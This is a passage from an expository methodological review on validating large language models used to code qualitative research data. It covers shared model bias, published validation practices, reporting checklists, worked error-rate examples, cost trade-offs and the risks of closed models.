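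Models are also easier to test for bias than people are. A researcher can give a model the same sentence in five separate requests, changing only the party name, and the model will not remember the earlier versions. A human coder would notice the repetition by the second or third version. Researchers can repeat this test on thousands of sentences, but they cannot bring back the assistants who coded a set of interviews in 2015 to test them. If objectivity requires that others can examine how a coder reaches its judgements, this is an advantage for models.

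Researchers who test a model for bias find only the biases they think of testing for, and they can't repeat a test if the vendor withdraws the model. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) consider the opacity of a central research tool a problem in itself. De Paoli answers that people trust aeroplanes without knowing how they work. But people can see whether an aeroplane has landed safely, and there is no comparable record of how well models interpret interviews.

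A shared model can also spread one bias across many studies. Suppose 20 teams estimate how common distrust of the police is, and each team's coders have their own bias, typically 5 percentage points in either direction. These biases partly cancel out, so the average of the 20 estimates will typically be off by only about 1.1 points. If all the teams use one model with a 5-point bias, the average will be off by 5 points.

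Human teams share some biases too, particularly if they all trained in similar departments. If each team's error combined a typical 3-point bias common to all teams with a separate 4-point bias of its own, a single team would still typically be off by 5 points, but the average of all 20 would be off by about 3.1. The advantage of human coders therefore depends on how much they differ from one another. Teams that use different models would regain some of this advantage, but probably not all of it, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

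## How researchers check model coding in practice

When many teams rely on the same few models, the best protection against a shared bias is for each team to check the model's codes on its own material. It is hard to tell how many teams do this. The two main reviews of published work give opposite impressions, largely because they count different things.

### Advice and practice in published papers

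Baumann and colleagues searched five databases for papers from 2022 to 2025 that tested models as coders for social science or gave advice on using them. Of the 93 papers they kept, 85 recommended models for coding, at least under some conditions, and 8 advised against it. But 48 of the 85 disregarded validation, and only 4 papers mentioned that coding errors could lead to false conclusions in the later analysis.

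These figures describe the advice researchers receive, not what they do. Of the 93 papers, 77 tested models on real data sets. Only the other 16 can have skipped such a test, so at least 32 of the 48 papers counted as disregarding validation ran one. Those papers probably scored a model on existing data and recommended it without telling readers to test it again on their own texts.

Kempny, Frings and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 published qualitative studies that used models and report that 97% included human verification of the output (*The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*). However, 45 of the 75 compared a model with human coders, so checking the output was part of their purpose. A team that uses a model as a routine tool has less reason to check it. "Verification" can also mean anything from scoring the model against independent human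 codes to reading its output. People who see a model's codes first tend to accept them.

Three quarters of the 75 studies reported no settings such as temperature, and 34 did not report whether they used a chat website, a programming interface or a model on their own computer. About ten gave no information about their prompts. Readers may therefore learn that someone checked the output but not which configuration produced it.

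### What researchers report about themselves

*Voices of Researchers* (2025) surveyed 214 qualitative researchers with an open-ended questionnaire between April and September 2024. The research team individually contacted experienced researchers who had published in indexed journals. Some already used AI, mostly ChatGPT, while others had never tried it. Respondents valued it for organising material, initial coding, transcription and translation, but worried about privacy, consent, unreliable results and shallow interpretation. In interviews for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2024), twenty qualitative researchers said that norms and tools for this work were lacking and urgently needed.

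Neither group was a random sample, so neither gives a reliable estimate of the share of qualitative researchers who use AI. The answers also date from 2024 or earlier, when the tools were much weaker.

The newer surveys come from companies that sell research software. Lumivero, which owns the widely used coding program NVivo, reports in *State of AI in Qualitative Research* that 61% of the researchers it surveyed manually review AI output against the source data. Madia, writing in a market research magazine, cites a Qualtrics survey of more than 3,000 researchers in 17 countries, 95% of whom either use AI tools regularly or are experimenting with them. The survey covers market researchers, whose clients and deadlines differ from those of academics. Madia calls the debate over AI in qualitative analysis settled, though 419 researchers had recently signed a letter rejecting the use of AI for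 reflexive work.

Self-reports cannot show how thoroughly researchers checked a model's codes. A researcher who reports reviewing them may have compared every code with its passage or glanced at a dozen. Most also know they are supposed to check, so they may overstate how much they did. A better test would be to insert 50 wrong codes into a model's output and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Journal rules and reporting checklists

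In *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (October 2024), Törnberg called the field "something of an academic Wild West" and proposed standards that included validating the model and testing how stable its codes are when the prompt changes. Journals and expert panels have since begun to set rules.

The management journal *Administrative Science Quarterly* published its guidelines in March 2026. ASQ (2026) accepts that using AI to apply categories fixed in advance "may make sense", but warns that relying on it for inductive analysis undermines theorizing. Authors must disclose their use of AI and should independently check any analysis it supported. The guidelines do not specify how to check, so an author could satisfy them with a careful validation or a quick read. In October 2026, another management journal, *Organization Science*, published an editorial on the subject,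 Murray (2026), in *Qualitative Research in the Age of AI*.

Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues present GUIDE-LLM, a 14-item checklist, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. A panel of 80 experts voted on what to include, and each item needed more than two thirds of the votes. The items cover the exact model version, how the researcher accessed it, its settings, the full prompts, human validation, any processing of the output, shared computer code and competing interests. Comparing the results with those of other models and assessing bias are optional because they did not get enough votes.

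GUIDE-LLM is a reporting standard, and Feuerriegel and colleagues do not intend it to prescribe how researchers use models. A team that did no human validation can complete the checklist by saying so. The checklist also doesn't ask for configurations that the team tried and discarded, so a researcher could fill in all 14 items truthfully after choosing the one prompt that gave a significant result. Still, a reader who knows the exact model version and prompt can try to repeat the coding. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a study in which participants practised conversations with a model, is one paper that includes a completed checklist.

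Another checklist, specifically for qualitative research, is still unfinished. It extends COREQ, a widely cited 2007 guide to reporting interview and focus group studies that offers little help with language models. In *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, Fehring, Frings and colleagues planned to finish the extension by December 2025. Their 2026 conference abstract, *COREQ+LLM*, still calls it an "emerging guideline" and describes a consultation with 141 experts. The planned topics include the researchers' own role in the analysis and how they refined their prompts. The second topic could fill the gap that GUIDE-LLM leaves.

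### Why each project needs its own check

A validation applies only to the configuration, codebook and body of text it used. Changing a single setting can make an unreliable model reliable, and a model that codes topics well may code sarcasm poorly.

Validation results depend on the body of text, even if the model behaves the same way on new material. Suppose a model finds 90% of disrespectful posts about the police and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A team validates it on a forum where 30% of posts are disrespectful, then uses it on a local news page where only 3% are.

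| | Forum | News page |
|---|---|---|
| Disrespectful posts | 30% | 3% |
| Posts the model flags | 30.5% | 7.6% |
| Flagged posts that are disrespectful | 89% | 36% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.85 | 0.49 |

Most of the posts that the model flags on the news page are not disrespectful, and the team would report more than twice the true rate. It could cite an excellent kappa from the forum without knowing that its estimate for the news page was wrong.

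### Checking a project step by step

Suppose a team wants to code 10,000 posts for disrespect towards the police and compare two groups of users.

The team begins by coding a few dozen posts and correcting the codebook. This catches gaps in the definition that the team might otherwise mistake for errors by the model. This step takes days of skilled work, but a team coding by hand would need a codebook too. The team should also set the level of agreement it needs. Fang and colleagues point out that if researchers set a target in advance, they know when to stop revising the prompt.

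People then code a random sample from each group without seeing the model's answers. This hand coding is usually the largest cost. The team uses part of the sample to develop prompts and holds back the rest to check that the prompts also work on posts that weren't used to write them. If a model is right on 90% of 100 held-out posts, its true accuracy could be from about 83% to 94%. With 400 posts, the range narrows to 87–93%.

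Rare codes need larger samples. If 3% of posts are disrespectful, 400 random posts will contain only about 12 disrespectful ones. A model that finds 9 of the 12 could have a true detection rate between about 47% and 91%. Fang and colleagues advise balancing the sample across codes. Researchers can do this by running the model once and sampling more heavily from the posts it flags, as long as they record each post's chance of selection.

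A script can record the configuration in minutes. The record should include the exact model version, the date, the full prompt, the settings and whether the system remembers earlier sessions, because one transcript may influence how a chatbot with memory codes the next. If the codes later change, the team can check whether it had changed the setup. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) also recommends reading and documenting the system card, in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and known limitations. Some system cards give little detail, and some models have none.

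Researchers may be unable to keep a complete record when they use commercial coding software. NVivo, MAXQDA and ATLAS.ti now have built-in AI features, and Lester and Paulus, in *The AI Dilemma in Qualitative Research*, criticize AI-assisted platforms for a lack of transparency about their algorithms and data security. If a team cannot find out which model coded its posts, it will not know when that model changes.

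The team next tries several prompts and models on the development posts. This helps it avoid using a poor model out of habit, though the benefit can be modest. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, choosing the model that did best on a human-coded sample lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. A team can try many options at little cost, but the more it tries, the more the best score tends to overstate accuracy. If ten prompts each code 85% of posts correctly and their errors are unrelated, the best of them will typically score about 90% on 100 development posts by luck. Scoring the chosen option on the held-out posts avoids this bias because those posts played no part in the choice.

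Once the team has chosen a configuration, it compares the model's errors in the two groups to catch false differences like the one in the earlier example, where the model wrongly flagged 5% of the other posts in one group and 15% in the second. This comparison requires more human coding. With 100 human-coded posts per group, a significance test would detect that gap in error rates only about half the time, and with 200 per group, about 80% of the time. Even if the gap is not statistically significant, the team should correct its estimate separately for each group.

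To guard against LLM hacking, the team publishes the result from every configuration it tried. This requires some computing and a longer appendix, and the team may have to publish results that weaken its main finding. It also relies on honesty unless the team registers its configurations publicly before the analysis. Baumann and colleagues found that requiring a result to hold across several configurations made false findings harder to produce. They also want researchers to release both the human and the model codes.

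Finally, researchers check the coding again whenever something changes, to catch errors that the original test could not have revealed. The work this takes depends on what has changed.

| What changes | What the team has to do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompt or settings | Run the new configuration on the held-out posts and compare it with the existing human codes | Low |
| Body of text, such as a new platform or language | Have people code a random sample of the new texts | High |
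| Definition of a code | Have people recode the sample for that code | Medium to high |

If the team revises the prompt because of what it saw in the held-out posts, those posts become development posts, and the team needs new ones for the final test.

### Checking can use up the savings

*On the Use of Large Language Models for Qualitative Synthesis* (2025) examines using models to combine findings from many qualitative studies. It concludes that verifying the result may take at least as much effort as doing the work by hand. Fang and colleagues also warn of hidden costs in training and experimentation, and think that manual coding can be cheaper for small projects.

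The objection is strongest for interpretive work. A team can estimate the error rate in 10,000 codes by checking a few hundred, because each code is a separate decision. But a synthesis is a single argument drawn from all the studies, so a person has to read them to know whether the synthesis left out something important.

Whether using a model to assign codes saves time depends on the size of the project. Suppose a person takes a minute to code a post. Two people who each code 200 development posts and 400 held-out posts would together need 20 hours. Testing prompts and reading errors might take another 20, for a total of 40. One person would need 167 hours to code 10,000 posts by hand, so using the model would save about three quarters of that time. Coding 2,400 posts by hand would take 40 hours, so using the model would save no time.

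But a team that only wants to compare two groups does not have to code every post. In the earlier example, correcting the model's codes with 200 human codes per group was about as precise as using 300 human codes per group without the model. Two people could code those 600 posts in 20 hours, half the time the checked model takes. The model is worth using when the team needs a code for every post, for example to find all the posts about one incident or to track disrespect week by week in many cities.

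### The human codes may be wrong

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that even a carefully coded sample may contain errors, which can make a good model look worse than it is.

The team can deal with much of this quickly. If the human codes and the model's codes are each right on 95% of 400 posts and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 38 posts. Another person could judge those posts in under an hour, without knowing which code came from the model. Checking some of the posts where the codes agree could also reveal shared mistakes, unless the new person makes the same ones.

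Fang and colleagues also mention a shortcut in which a strong model codes the sample and people verify its codes. This saves time, but the people may accept the model's mistakes. A team that uses this shortcut should have people code some of the posts independently to find out how often that happens.

Errors in human codes make it hard to tell which of two good models is better when they score 90% and 91%. The same codes can still reveal that a model codes every mention of a gun as use of force, a problem the team would miss if it skipped the human sample altogether.

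### Closed models can disappear

Companies can change or withdraw a commercial model without notice, as Feuerriegel and colleagues point out. Some newer models, including GPT-5, also no longer let users set the temperature. Another team may therefore be unable to repeat a study even if the original researchers reported everything. This affects most published work, since 93% of the studies that Kempny and colleagues reviewed used OpenAI's GPT models.

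Open-weight models avoid much of the problem. Their developers publish the trained model as a file that a research team can store and run indefinitely. The texts also stay on the team's own computers, which helps keep interviews confidential. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, the open-weight Qwen2.5 32B led to wrong conclusions about as often as GPT-4o did. But most researchers' office computers aren't powerful enough to run a model of that size. Only 5 of the 75 studies that Kempny and colleagues reviewed ran a model locally.

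Even an open model may not produce identical codes each time. Fang and colleagues warn that small differences in the computing environment can change the output, so researchers have to store their software versions along with the model.

Researchers can also test a study by repeating it with a different model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that the most meaningful replication is for independent teams to run the same procedure on other model families and later versions. If the finding holds with a different model, losing the original model matters little. If it does not, other researchers need the original texts and codes so that they can code a sample by hand and see which model was wrong. A team that cannot share its interviews because they are confidential has more reason than most to use a model it can keep, so that it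 can rerun the coding itself when someone questions the result.
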